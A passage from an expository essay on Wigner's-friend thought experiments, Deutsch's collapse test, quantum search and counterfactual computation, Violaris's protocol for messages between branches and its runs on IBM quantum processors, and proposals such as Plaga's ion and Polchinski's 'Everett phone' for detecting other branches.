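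Nurgalieva and Renner work through the main approaches one by one. Most of them agree about the pass rate and disagree about what happened to the friend:

| Approach | What the friend saw | Test for \|+⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | 0 in one branch and 1 in the other | Passes every time |
| Bohmian mechanics | One result, fixed by the positions of the particles | Passes every time |
| Relational view, QBism, Copenhagen with a movable boundary | One result relative to the friend, none relative to the controller | Passes every time |
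| Copenhagen with a fixed boundary, friend on the quantum side | Nothing, because the friend doesn't count as an observer | Passes every time |
| Copenhagen with a fixed boundary, friend on the classical side | One result | Not a legitimate measurement |
| Spontaneous collapse | One result | Passes half the time once collapse has acted |

QBism treats a quantum state as one agent's personal degrees of belief about its future experiences. Copenhagen views draw a boundary between what one describes with quantum theory and what one describes in ordinary language. According to *Copenhagenish interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2025), anyone who wants to reason about an observer's results must put that observer on the classical side of this boundary. A controller who treats the friend as a quantum system therefore can't also ask what the friend saw.

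Nurgalieva and Renner conclude that running the experiment would rule out some interpretations, whereas Vedral says that no experiment can tell interpretations apart. They disagree mostly about what counts as an interpretation. Spontaneous-collapse models change the Schrödinger equation, so Vedral would class them as rival theories rather than interpretations, and all three expect the experiment to test them.

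Even so, a program may be a poor choice of friend for testing those models. In the original version by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, each particle undergoes a random collapse about once in 10¹⁶ seconds, and the collapse of one particle also collapses the state of everything entangled with its position. If the friend's two memory states put 10²² particles in clearly different places, the superposition lasts about a millionth of a second. If they move only a million particles, it lasts about 300 years. A friend on a quantum computer might move that few, and it would then pass the test even if the model were true. A pass by an artificial intelligence would be evidence mainly against the idea that observation itself causes collapse, and only for people who accept the program as an observer. *Relative Facts of Relational Quantum Mechanics are Incompatible with Quantum Mechanics* (2022) criticizes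 Deutsch for describing the friend's measurement only vaguely, though clearly as a unitary process.

Deutsch took the note and the passes together as evidence that two parallel universes existed between the measurement and its reversal. Cavalcanti replies that this follows only if the quantum state is a physical thing, as Everett held and QBists deny. The pass rate alone distinguishes collapse from no collapse, and the note only confirms to the controller that an observation took place. The friend may instead have seen a single result that the reversal then erased, as in Bohmian mechanics, but by the Local Friendliness theorem that view requires influences outside the future light cone of a free choice. The friend in Deutsch's test can thus learn that its measurement caused no collapse but, like Albert's automaton, it can't learn that it had a second self.

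### Two branches and a joint fact

If the controller can recombine two versions of an agent, perhaps they can divide up a task and pool their findings. The smallest example is a function f that takes one bit and returns one bit. Let version 0 of the friend find out f(0) and version 1 find out f(1), by consulting a black box that computes f. The state becomes

(|0⟩|knows f(0)⟩ + |1⟩|knows f(1)⟩)/√2.

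Reading the friend's memory now gives one of the two values at random and destroys access to the other. The same limit applies to any number of inputs. The essay *What's wrong---and what's right---about quantum parallelism* explains that after a quantum computer evaluates a function on every input in superposition, reading the result gives the value for only one of them.

Interference can do something else. Have the friend multiply its term by −1 if the value it found is 1, and then erase the value by consulting the box again in reverse. The qubit is left in one of these states:

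- |+⟩ if f(0) = f(1) = 0, and −|+⟩ if f(0) = f(1) = 1
- |−⟩ if f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, and −|−⟩ if f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0

A Hadamard gate turns |+⟩ into |0⟩ and |−⟩ into |1⟩, so measuring the qubit gives f(0) XOR f(1), which is 0 if the two values are the same and 1 if they differ. The reunited friend therefore learns with certainty whether both versions found the same value, which neither version knew before. But the friend can't learn either value, since |+⟩ and −|+⟩ differ only in an overall sign, which no measurement can detect.

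This does not save any effort. The friend consulted the box twice, once to learn the value and once to erase it from memory, and an ordinary agent with two consultations would know both f(0) and f(1). Deutsch's 1985 method skips the erasure and measures the qubit and the recorded value together. Half the time this yields the XOR, and otherwise it yields "fail" and the information is lost, so the method also needs two consultations on average.

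Deutsch illustrated the method with a program that takes a day to make one stock market forecast, when the best investment strategy depends on two. A single ordinary processor would finish a day too late. The quantum version delivers the strategy in time on about half of all days, and the investor doesn't invest on the others. The advantage is that it can meet the deadline, though it saves no running time on average.

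Deutsch also proved that this kind of pooling never saves time on average. Two functions of N inputs can differ on only one input and still have different joint facts. After the computer has written the values into a blank register in superposition, the states for two such functions overlap by 1 − 1/N. If a measurement finds the joint fact with probability p, the successful parts of the two states are perfectly distinguishable, so they add nothing to the overlap, and the rest can add at most 1 − p. Unitary evolution preserves overlaps, so 1 − 1/N is at most 1 − p, and p is at most 1/N. Finding the joint fact therefore takes at least N runs on average, and working out the values one by one takes N. For three values, the best method Deutsch could find needed five runs.

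The version that textbooks now call Deutsch's algorithm needs only one consultation and never fails. It starts the answer qubit in |−⟩ instead of leaving it blank. Flipping |−⟩ only changes its sign, so when the box adds f(x) to the answer qubit, the term for x changes sign if f(x) = 1, and the answer qubit stays in |−⟩. No memory records f(0) or f(1) in either term, so nothing needs to be erased. In this example, the saving appears only when there are no longer two agents who each know a value of f.

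### Searching a million drawers

The limits are clearer with more branches. Suppose one of a million drawers contains a key, and the friend splits into a million versions that each open a different drawer. After one look, one version has the key. If the versions could pool their findings, that one look would be enough for all of them to learn where the key is. But the version with the key has a Born weight of one in a million, and linearity prevents it from affecting how the others evolve.

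In 1996 Lov Grover found the best way to use interference for this search. All drawers start with the same amplitude. In each round, the searcher reverses the sign of the amplitude for the drawer with the key, without keeping a record of having seen it. The searcher then reflects every amplitude about their average. With four drawers and the key in the third, the amplitudes go from (½, ½, ½, ½) to (½, ½, −½, ½). The average is now ¼, and reflecting about it gives (0, 0, 1, 0), so one round finds the key with certainty.

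For N drawers, Grover's method takes about (π/4)√N rounds. A million drawers take about 785 rounds, while someone opening them one at a time needs 500,000 looks on average. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum method can improve on this quadratic speed-up by more than a constant factor. When the amplitude is spread evenly, each drawer has an amplitude of 1/√N, so reversing the sign of one drawer's amplitude changes the state by only 2/√N. It takes about √N such changes before the state differs clearly from what it would be with no key.

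To find the XOR of N values of a function, a quantum computer needs to evaluate the function N/2 times, half as many as an ordinary computer. The gains are much larger when the function has a regular structure. Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers finds the period of a function, which is a property of its values taken together at an enormous number of inputs, without producing a list of those values.

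### Answers from a computer that did not run

Counterfactual computation looks like the purest case of learning from another branch. A qubit switches a computer off (|0⟩) or on (|1⟩). When on, the computer runs and works out a yes-or-no answer r. If r = 1, it changes an output bit from 0 to 1. If r = 0, everything returns to its starting state, as if the computer had stayed off.

The switch passes through a Hadamard gate, the computer acts, and the switch passes through a second Hadamard gate. If r = 0, the switch always returns to 0. If r = 1, the output bit records whether the computer ran, which destroys the interference, and the four combinations of switch and output each have probability ¼. If the agent finds the switch at 1 and the output at 0, it can conclude that r = 1, because the switch could never read 1 if r were 0. Yet the output shows that the computer did not run. The quantum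 bomb tester, a well-known thought experiment, uses the same logic.

When r = 1, the agent can improve its odds of learning the answer without running the computer by turning the switch in many small steps and checking the output after each one. This works 78 per cent of the time with ten steps and 98 per cent with a hundred. When r = 0, however, the switch gradually turns all the way to "on", so the agent learns the answer only by running the computer. Graeme Mitchison and Richard Jozsa proved in 2001 that this trade-off is general. The probability of learning "yes" without a run when the answer is yes, plus the probability of learning "no" without a run when the answer is no, can't exceed 1.

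In many-worlds terms, the computer did run in another part of the quantum state, and the agent benefits because that run prevented interference. The agent still needs a working computer connected to its own switch. It can't use this method to learn what a branch copy has seen elsewhere. Whether a branch copy could deliberately send it a message is a separate problem.

### Does each branch do part of the work?

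Deutsch described a quantum computer as delegating subtasks to copies of itself in other universes, and challenged defenders of the conventional interpretations to explain where else the answer was computed. The argument is still popular. In 2024, Google's *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip* reported that the chip took under five minutes to do a benchmark calculation that would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years, and suggested that this "lends credence" to the idea that quantum computation occurs in many parallel universes. In *The Google Willow thing*, Aaronson answered that the result adds nothing new to the debate because it confirms what quantum mechanics already predicted. The result therefore doesn't favor any one of the interpretations that share those predictions.

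Steane (2000), in *A quantum computer only needs one universe*, argues that a quantum computer performs "many computations simultaneously" only in a heavily qualified and somewhat misleading sense. *On the Physical Explanation for Quantum Computational Speedup* (2013) describes two camps on where the speed-up comes from. One attributes it to evaluating a function on many inputs at once. The other, which includes Steane, holds that a quantum computer finds a global property of the function with fewer computations than an ordinary computer needs.

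Deutsch's picture has a basis in the mathematics, since linearity means the state contains a term for every input. But it misleads people about what they can do with those terms. If a million workers each opened one drawer, whoever found the key could shout, and the search would be over after one look. A quantum search of a million drawers takes hundreds of rounds because the terms can only add to or cancel one another, and they can do that only if nothing records what happened in each. Branches in the full sense have many such records, which makes them useless as parallel processors.

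## Can copies in different branches send each other messages?

Physicists usually hold that linearity prevents versions of an agent in different branches from communicating. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) still relies on this rule to argue that if two observers can talk to each other, they must share a branch. Earlier attempts to avoid the rule either changed quantum theory, as in Joseph Polchinski's "Everett phone", or used an ion isolated from both branches, as R. Plaga suggested. In *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, Violaris (2026) keeps the ordinary theory and adds an outside controller, Wigner, who can operate on both branches of a sealed laboratory at once. At the end of her protocol, the copy of Wigner's friend who remembers seeing 0 has a message written by the copy who saw 1.

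The algebra is correct, but a run that never contains a second branch can end the same way, so the message isn't evidence that the receiver has a copy.

### The protocol, register by register

The laboratory has five registers:

- Q is the qubit that the friend measures.
- R is the number of the room the friend enters afterwards, room 0 or room 1.
- F is the state of the friend, who becomes friend-0 or friend-1.
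- M is the friend's memory of the message.
- P is a sheet of paper.

Q starts in |+⟩ and everything else starts at 0. The friend has agreed beforehand to compose a message for the other version and write it on the paper after seeing 1, and to leave the paper alone after seeing 0. In the simplest case, the message is a single bit m, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The friend composes it with their own program, V, which writes m into a blank memory if F is 1 and does nothing if F is 0.

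In the states below, the first bracket holds Q, R and F together, the next holds the memory, and the last holds the paper.

1. Split. The friend measures the qubit and walks into the matching room: (|000⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |111⟩|0⟩|0⟩)/√2.
2. Compose. The friend runs V: (|000⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |111⟩|m⟩|0⟩)/√2.
3. Copy. A controlled-NOT writes the memory onto the paper: (|000⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |111⟩|m⟩|m⟩)/√2.
4. Uncompute. Wigner runs V backwards (written V†), which clears the memory but leaves the paper: (|000⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |111⟩|0⟩|m⟩)/√2.
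5. Swap. Wigner flips Q, R and F, but not the memory or the paper: (|111⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |000⟩|0⟩|m⟩)/√2.
6. Recompute. V runs again, and it acts only where F is now 1: (|111⟩|m⟩|0⟩ + |000⟩|0⟩|m⟩)/√2.

If m is 1, the final state is (|111⟩|1⟩|0⟩ + |000⟩|0⟩|1⟩)/√2. Friend-0 has a 1 on the paper and no memory of composing it, while friend-1 remembers composing a 1 and has a blank page. Longer messages work the same way, with one memory qubit and one paper qubit for each bit. The friends can also trade messages. If V makes friend-0 compose a and friend-1 compose b, the same six steps end in

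(|000⟩|a⟩|b⟩ + |111⟩|b⟩|a⟩)/√2,

where each version remembers its own message and holds the other's.

Violaris published the protocol in January 2026 and revised it in September. The January version stopped after the swap, so the sender forgot the message and could remember at most that they had written something. It also cleared the memory differently, by using the paper to flip each memory bit back to 0.

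Violaris first argued that the sender had to forget the message. If the memory still holds m during the swap, the result is (|111⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |000⟩|m⟩|m⟩)/√2. Friend-0 then has both the page and the memory of composing it, so the two minds have become mixed up and nobody has received a message. This is a good reason to clear the memory before the swap, but running V once more afterwards gives the sender the message back, so the original claim was too strong. The revised protocol includes this step.

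Running V backwards adds the condition that the friend must compose the message deterministically. Suppose friend-1 chooses between two messages by measuring a fresh qubit that is equally likely to give either result. Once the paper holds a record of the choice, the two alternatives can't interfere, and V† returns a blank memory only half the time.

### Why Wigner swaps the friends and not the messages

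Violaris proves that if Wigner doesn't know the message, he can't use a fixed operation for the simpler approach of leaving the friends where they are and exchanging what is on their papers.

In a two-bit example, 00 represents a blank page. If the message is 01, Wigner needs an operation that exchanges 00 and 01. If it is 10, he needs one that exchanges 00 and 10. No single operation can do both, because it would have to turn the same blank page into 01 in one case and 10 in the other. Reading the message first doesn't help, because Wigner would become entangled with the branches and could no longer act on both together.

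Swapping the friends avoids this problem because Wigner knows in advance how they differ. In the model they differ by one bit, so he flips it. Violaris also gives a ten-bit example, in which friend-0 has become 0101110101 and friend-1 has become 1101100100. Wigner flips the first, sixth and tenth bits, where the strings differ. As the friends go on living separate lives, they differ in more bits. Versions that have barely diverged are much easier to swap, and Violaris compares them to twins and more diverged versions to cousins.

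For a person, the list would include every displaced atom. Aaronson, Atia and Susskind proved that a controller who could make this swap could also detect the superposition with about the same effort. Instead of carrying messages, Wigner could therefore run a joint test on the laboratory and at least learn whether the friend's measurement had caused a collapse.

### The same run with only one branch

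Now prepare the qubit in |1⟩ instead of |+⟩. The friend sees 1 with certainty and there is no second term. After each of the six steps, the state is

|111⟩|0⟩|0⟩ → |111⟩|m⟩|0⟩ → |111⟩|m⟩|m⟩ → |111⟩|0⟩|m⟩ → |000⟩|0⟩|m⟩ → |000⟩|0⟩|m⟩.

The run ends with a friend who remembers seeing 0, has no memory of composing anything, and holds friend-1's message. But no other branch existed at any stage. The friend composed the message as friend-1, and Wigner then erased the memory of composing it and changed the record of the result from 1 to 0, so the message came from the receiver's own past.

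A run that starts with the qubit in |0⟩ ends in |111⟩|m⟩|0⟩. The friend then remembers seeing 1 and composing m, but has a blank page. The last step created the memory of composing m, since V had done nothing until then.

Because quantum evolution is linear, the full protocol is the sum of these two runs. The term that starts with outcome 1 ends with friend-0 holding the message, and the term that starts with outcome 0 ends with friend-1 without it. Friend-0 therefore receives the message in the same term in which friend-1 wrote it.

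Suppose, then, that the friend's measurement causes a collapse. Half of the runs continue from |1⟩ and end with friend-0 holding the message. The other half continue from |0⟩ and end with friend-1 holding a blank page. If there is no collapse, the final state contains both of these endings, each with a Born weight of ½. In symbols,

P(message | friend-0, no collapse) = P(message | friend-0, collapse) = 1.

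The message therefore doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. Longer messages and repeated runs don't change them either, since each one multiplies the odds by 1. In Deutsch's 1985 test, by contrast, each pass favours "no collapse" by two to one.

### Were the messages moved, or the friends transformed?

Violaris identifies the friends by their states, so friend-0 is whoever has F = 0. On this view, Wigner moves the friends between branches, and friend-0 ends up with the page that friend-1 left behind. She recognises another reading, in which the swap turns each friend into the other while the pages stay where they are. She considers the two readings indistinguishable at the model's level of abstraction and leaves the choice between them to the philosophy of identity.

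The readings lead to the same final state when the amplitudes are equal, but to different states when they are unequal. Violaris works through a case where the term with outcome 0 has a Born weight of ⅓ and the term with outcome 1 has a weight of ⅔. Friend-0 has a weight of ⅓ before the swap, but holds the message and has a weight of ⅔ afterwards. If the message had travelled to friend-0's branch, friend-0 would still have a weight of ⅓. The message's weight stays at ⅔ throughout, and Violaris proves that no operation independent of the message can change it. This fits better with the idea that the friend in the message's branch has been transformed.

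If a stray photon carrying a record of the result leaves the laboratory before the swap, Wigner's flips don't reach it. The message still arrives, because the swap doesn't depend on interference, but friend-0 now remembers seeing 0 in a branch where the photon recorded 1. Wigner could hide the discrepancy by catching the photon and flipping it too. He would have to do this for every record outside the paper to make the branch look as though it had always belonged to friend-0.

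Aaronson has reportedly made a similar objection. *Сигнал із паралельної реальності*, an article from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна that cites Popular Mechanics, reports that he holds that no information moves between worlds in this process. The observer who composed the message disappears from its branch, and a copy who didn't compose it takes that observer's place. Fraza's *Фізики запропонували експеримент для зв’язку з мультивсесвітом* (2026) also reports that he sees the process as replacing an observer's state. Both accounts are second-hand and describe the version in which the sender forgets. The objection also applies to the revised version, since the final step only restores the sender's memory.

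Aaronson has also expressed doubts about the whole family of thought experiments. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, he writes that an observer that someone could manipulate in superposition would be "radically unlike any physical system" people have experience with. He therefore doesn't claim to know whether such an observer would be conscious, or of what.

Whether the protocol counts as communication depends on how one tracks the friends. If friend-0 is whoever has F = 0, then what friend-1 writes determines what friend-0 later reads, which is a form of influence. If one instead follows each term of the superposition from start to finish, the friend who reads the message is a later stage of the friend who wrote it. In both cases, an earlier state of the machine influences a later one, which works just as well when there is only one branch.

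### Would a new proof on the paper rule out Bohmian mechanics?

Suppose friend-0 starts with a blank page, and after Wigner's operation the page contains a mathematical proof that nobody has seen before. Violaris argues that somebody must have created this knowledge, and that if only agents can create knowledge, the proof is evidence that friend-1 physically existed and was just as real as friend-0.

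The argument borrows from a puzzle about time travel. A traveller copies a proof from a book in the future, takes it back, and publishes it, and the published proof becomes the one in the book. The story is logically consistent, but nobody ever worked out the proof. Violaris suggests that a single-world theory also leaves friend-0's proof unexplained. Her test is meant to go further than Deutsch's by distinguishing many worlds from single-world theories without collapse, such as Bohmian mechanics.

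But in Bohmian mechanics, the proof does have an author. In half of the runs, the friend's particles start in the part of the guiding wave with outcome 1. They carry out the steps of composing and writing down the proof, and Wigner's operations then rearrange them into friend-0. The ink on the page keeps the two parts of the wave separate during the swap, so the particles can't cross between them. Friend-0 therefore reads a proof composed when friend-0's own particles were arranged as friend-1.

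In the other half of the runs, the particles start in the part with outcome 0 and end up as friend-1 with a blank page. This friend-1 also remembers the proof, because the same particles composed it in the last step. In both cases the proof has an author in the same world and an ordinary origin, unlike the time traveller's proof. The same explanation works if the wavefunction collapses at the moment of measurement.

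The page would support Violaris's conclusion only if it changed in the term that started with outcome 0, where nothing had worked out the proof. Linearity rules out such a change. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* finds that the Everettian and Bohmian approaches both give a consistent account of Wigner's-friend experiments.

### Simulating a copy instead of hearing from it

Violaris considers whether someone who knew friend-1's state in complete detail could predict what friend-1 would write. If the creation of knowledge is fundamentally unpredictable, as she supposes it may be, then neither Wigner nor friend-0, who has had different experiences, could predict the message. She adds that if they could, the protocol would still be valid but trivial, since everyone involved could work out the message for themselves.

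The revised protocol makes it hard to argue that the message m is unpredictable in this way. The program V has to produce the same message when it runs again in the last step, so V and its starting data must already determine m. There may be no shortcut for finding m, but Friend-0 can always find it by setting aside spare memory, running V there with the input "I saw 1", and reading the output.

Friend-0 has access to the same information as friend-1. The laboratory is sealed, so everything friend-1 could consult was already inside before the split. If friend-1 finds the answer by opening a box in room 1, friend-0 can open the same box. If friend-1 uses a fresh quantum measurement to choose what to write, friend-0 can perform the same measurement and will get each possible message with the same probability as friend-1. Friend-0 can't learn which message a particular version of friend-1 got,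 with or without the protocol.

Wigner can even use the friend itself for the simulation. Start with a qubit that is certainly 0, so that there is only friend-0. Wigner flips Q, R and F, runs V, copies the result to the paper, runs V backwards, and flips the three registers back:

|000⟩|0⟩|0⟩ → |111⟩|0⟩|0⟩ → |111⟩|m⟩|0⟩ → |111⟩|m⟩|m⟩ → |111⟩|0⟩|m⟩ → |000⟩|0⟩|m⟩.

Friend-0 again has the message on the paper and doesn't remember writing it. This time the friend actually saw 0 at the start and then spent a while as friend-1.

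The protocol doesn't save any work compared with simulation. Suppose each friend needs a month to solve a different problem, and they then trade answers. The revised protocol runs V forwards, backwards and forwards again, which takes three months. A single friend could solve both problems in two months. Wigner could clear the memory faster with the January method, but V would still have to run twice, so the exchange would take two months. As with Deutsch's stock market forecasts, two branches don't provide two computers' worth of useful answers.

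Fraza reports on a popular hope for "multiverse arbitrage", in which a trader gets market prices from another branch and profits from them in this one. The protocol doesn't provide a way to do this. Market prices leave records on millions of computers and in people's heads, so Wigner would have to include all of these in the sealed laboratory and know how to swap them.

By running a simulation, friend-0 may learn a good deal about how a version that saw 1 would think and what it would write. But the simulation would give the same result whether or not such a version exists, so it provides no evidence that one does. If the program is detailed enough to count as an agent, running it also creates a duplicate in friend-0's own branch.

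### What the runs on quantum computers measured

The smallest versions of the circuit run on existing quantum computers. Altman (2026), in *Wigner's Friend as a Circuit*, ran the January version on five qubits of IBM's ibm_fez processor, 20,000 times for each type of measurement.

One of these measurements was the visibility, which shows how reliably the room label and the paper are correlated. Among the runs in which the paper reads 1, it is the size of the difference between the fraction with room label 0 and the fraction with room label 1. The visibility would be 1 for an ideal circuit, and a simulation of the processor's known noise had predicted 0.938. On the hardware it was 0.877, which means that the room label had the more common value in about 94 per cent of those runs.

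The visibility alone doesn't show that the message changed branches. Without the swap, the paper would read 1 only in room 1, and the visibility would still be 1 because it doesn't depend on the sign of the difference. It also doesn't show that there was a superposition. If a coin toss had set the qubit to 0 or 1 before each run, an ideal circuit would still have had a visibility of 1. Altman points out that random disturbances of the signs between terms can leave the visibility nearly unchanged, and therefore also measured two other quantities.

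The X-coherence witness is a four-qubit version of the joint test X⊗X. It flips the measured qubit, the room label, the friend and the paper together. Its average would be 1 for the ideal final state and 0 for a mixture of the two terms. On the hardware it was 0.840, which is good evidence that the superposition survived most of the time. It also shows that the unmeasured fifth qubit kept little record of the branch, since a perfect record would have made the average 0. Altman estimates that a random change of sign in the friend's qubit in 8 per cent of runs would produce about the same shortfall from 1.

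The corresponding witness for Y, another standard qubit operation, was −0.811, against an ideal value of −1. The same circuit without the swap would ideally give +1, so the negative sign is evidence for the swap, which the visibility can't provide.

*Inter-branch message transfer on superconducting quantum processors* (Cogburn, 2026) describes tests of longer messages, up to 32 bits, on four IBM processors. Messages containing a single 1 and otherwise only 0s were the easiest to send. At 32 bits, they arrived intact in about 7 per cent of the relevant runs on the worst processor and 68 per cent on the best. Messages made entirely of 1s needed many more operations. The longest that arrived intact more than a tenth of the time had 4 bits on the worst processor and 24 on the best.

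Cogburn also tested the circuit with parts left out. Without the swap, the message stayed in room 1. Without the uncomputing step, the message still arrived, but the memory kept a record of it. When Cogburn varied the amplitudes, the message kept its original Born weight while the friends exchanged theirs, as Violaris had proved. To test "cousins", Cogburn gave the friend 16 more qubits and made up to 16 of them differ between the branches. The transfer became less reliable as more of them differed.

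Cogburn's measurements all read each qubit as 0 or 1. Their ideal values, like that of Altman's visibility, would be the same if a coin toss replaced the superposition. Both papers state that their experiments don't distinguish between interpretations of quantum mechanics. Altman's coherence witnesses do constrain theories in which the superposition's terms lose their coherence, but only for a handful of qubits. Bohmian mechanics predicts the same values for these witnesses as many worlds does.

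These experiments also had no agent. A quantum gate stood in for the friend's decision to write, and the experimenters chose the messages in advance. According to РБК-Україна, scientists expect quantum computers that can run a general artificial intelligence in superposition within 10 to 20 years. An AI friend could compose a message that surprised everyone, including Wigner. But a run that started with the qubit in |1⟩ would deliver the same message to friend-0, because the algebra holds for any deterministic program V.

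## Could an instrument detect another branch directly?

If quantum theory is exactly linear, no instrument in one branch can register what happens in another. A slight nonlinearity might let an ordinary voltmeter do so. Several groups have looked for such a signal, using equipment that needs no sealed laboratory or outside controller.

### An ion shared between two branches

Plaga's *Proposal for an experimental test of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics* (1997) argues that an instrument could detect another branch without any change to quantum theory. In the proposed experiment, an experimenter called Silvia keeps a single mercury ion in a trap, in its lowest energy state. She sends a photon at a polarising filter that lets it through half the time. If her detector registers the photon, she switches on a microwave source that excites the ion. If it doesn't, she leaves the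 source off, waits, and uses a laser to check whether the ion is excited.

By then Silvia and her equipment have branched, but the ion is well isolated. Plaga estimated that stray gas in an existing trap would make it decohere after about eight seconds. Plaga argued that until then the ion is a "gateway state" that both branches can influence, so the Silvia who saw no photon should sometimes find the ion excited. One simplified calculation gave a probability of about 16 per cent.

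Call the two branches |W₁⟩ (photon detected) and |W₂⟩ (no photon), and the ion's states |g⟩ (lowest) and |e⟩ (excited). The microwaves are on only in the first branch, so

|W₁⟩|g⟩ → |W₁⟩|e⟩ and |W₂⟩|g⟩ → |W₂⟩|g⟩.

By linearity,

(|W₁⟩ + |W₂⟩)|g⟩/√2 → (|W₁⟩|e⟩ + |W₂⟩|g⟩)/√2.

The Silvia who saw no photon always finds the ion in |g⟩. Isolating the ion only ensures that its state is the same in both branches before the pulse. The pulse then makes the ion's state another record of the branch.

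Plaga's final state has an excited ion in both terms. The argument is that the excited part of the ion's wave spreads over the unexcited part almost at once, so both Silvias measure the same thing. But two parts of a wave can overlap in space and still belong to different terms, because Silvia and her detector are in different states in each.

A common objection to the proposal is that the second Silvia would receive energy from nowhere. Plaga replies that energy has to be conserved only across all the branches together, and that one Silvia loses what the other gains. This reply is reasonable, but the experiment would fail even if the two ion states had exactly the same energy, because the algebra would be the same and the second Silvia would still find the ion as she left it. Measuring the ion instead of exciting it wouldn't help the first Silvia, since that also doesn't change the second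 term.

*Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes* also concludes that, for decohered branches in general, the probabilities in one don't depend on what anyone does in the others. Many worlds and collapse therefore both predict that Plaga's experiment will find nothing. An excited ion would be evidence against linear quantum theory itself.

### Weinberg's theory and the Everett phone

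In 1989, the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics. According to Physics Today's *Does Quantum Mechanics Have Nonlinear Terms?* (1989), he wanted experimenters to test quantum mechanics itself to high precision and offered his theory as a possible alternative to test it against.

In ordinary quantum mechanics, a fixed operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a state evolves. In Weinberg's nonlinear theory, the Hamiltonian depends on the state. *Why quantum dynamics is linear* illustrates this with a spin, the quantum version of a tiny magnet, whose direction can circle a vertical axis like a tilted top. In Weinberg's theory, the rate of circling depends on the spin's average direction. Suppose the rate is κv, where κ is a small positive constant and v is the vertical component of that average direction, from +1 for up to −1 for down. Seen from above,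 the spin turns anticlockwise when v is positive and clockwise when v is negative.

Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski each found that a theory like this allows signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled spins that always give the same result when both measure along the same axis, whether vertical or tilted towards the east. If Alice measures along the axis halfway between up and east, Bob's spin then points either up and east or down and west. In this theory, his spin turns about the vertical axis, anticlockwise from east to north in the first case and clockwise from west to north in the second. After a quarter turn, Bob measures it along the north–south axis and finds "north" 85 per cent of the time. If Alice measures along the vertical axis instead, Bob's spin points straight up or straight down, and he finds "north" only half the time. Bob can therefore tell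 which axis Alice chose from how often he finds "north", however far away she is.

Polchinski looked for a version of the theory without this problem. *Time and M-theory* (2007) gives both his rule and Weinberg's. Weinberg's rule applies the nonlinear formula separately to each term of the distant partner's state and then adds the results. Polchinski's adds the terms first and applies the formula once, so what happens to Bob's spin depends only on that spin's reduced state. Alice's choice of axis can't change that state, in which v is 0, so the signal disappears.

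However, the partner may also be an observer with a memory, in which case adding the terms means averaging over branches. Polchinski (1991), in *Weinberg's nonlinear quantum mechanics and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox*, concluded that forbidding faster-than-light signals in nonlinear quantum mechanics necessarily allows communication between branches. He called this an "Everett phone". With the spin from the example above, it works like this:

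1. An observer measures whether the spin is up or down, and branches into two versions with equal Born weight.
2. The version who saw "down" is the sender. To send 0, the sender leaves the spin down. To send 1, the sender flips it up.
3. The version who saw "up" is the receiver, and turns the spin to point east, where its vertical component is 0.
4. The average of v over the two branches is now −½ for a 0 and +½ for a 1. The receiver's spin therefore turns towards the south for a 0 and towards the north for a 1.
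5. After a quarter turn, the receiver measures the spin along the north–south axis and reads the bit.

In Polchinski's original protocol, the receiver leaves the spin alone until the final measurement. Step 3 adapts the protocol to the simple rule used here.

The sender's choice changes the receiver's own term, and no controller has to swap anyone, unlike in Violaris's linear protocol. Maimone, Scelza and Naddeo (2018) note in *A natural cure for causality violations in Newton-Schrödinger equation* that such a phone could in principle test for parallel worlds without the detailed knowledge of human perception that Deutsch's thought experiment needs. Polchinski found the phone even more bizarre than faster-than-light signalling but added, in a passage Violaris quotes, that it isn't clearly inconsistent. In *Comments on "Weinberg's Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics"*, Mielnik disputes an earlier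 step in the argument, holding that Polchinski's rule does not produce a nonlinear theory free of faster-than-light signals.

Polchinski also doubted that anyone could use the phone. In a passage quoted in *Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014), he warns that the enormous number of other branches would probably dilute the effect. The average in step 4 includes all of them. If the world has already split evenly twenty times, and the other branches contribute nothing to v, the sender's and receiver's branches together have a weight of about one in a million. The quarter turn then takes about a million times longer. Any spins at the same place in the other branches would add an unknown amount to the average and may hide the message.

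The first experimental tests have the same problem. Cramer (1991) reports in *Quantum Telephones to Other Universes, to Times Past* that several groups had looked for Weinberg's nonlinearity in atoms and found none. Polchinski pointed out that the analysis of such tests assumed the equipment started in one definite state and ignored earlier branchings.

### Fields that respond to an average over branches

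Kaplan and Rajendran (2021), in *A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics*, built nonlinearity into quantum field theory, which describes forces such as electromagnetism. In their theory, a charged particle responds to the field in its own branch and, much more weakly, to the average field over the whole quantum state. If A is the local field and ⟨A⟩ is the average, the particle feels

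(A + ε⟨A⟩)/(1 + ε),

where ε measures the strength of the nonlinearity. If the field is the same in every branch, ⟨A⟩ equals A and the formula gives A again. If a voltage of V is on in half of the branches by weight, a voltmeter in the other half should read about εV/2.

The average field at a point depends only on sources in its past light cone, so the influence travels no faster than light. The influence also survives decoherence, because the average depends only on the Born weights and the field in each branch. Two versions of an agent could therefore affect each other long after their branches had fully decohered.

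This would remove the limit on searching a million drawers. The version of the friend who found the key could switch on a radio transmitter, and the others could pick up the signal. With a million equally weighted versions, each receiver would get only ε/1,000,000 of the transmitter's field, but a sensitive enough detector could register it. Kaplan and Rajendran therefore expect the theory to allow large-scale parallel computing and the parallelisation of any other effort.

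A century of precise measurements had hardly constrained ε. In a typical hydrogen experiment, each atom's position is spread over a region about a thousand times wider than the atom, so the average field is spread out too and barely shifts the atom's energy levels. Kaplan and Rajendran estimated that existing hydrogen data limited ε only to about 10⁻⁴. Data on trapped ions gave a limit of about 10⁻⁵, but only for positive ε.

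### Three searches

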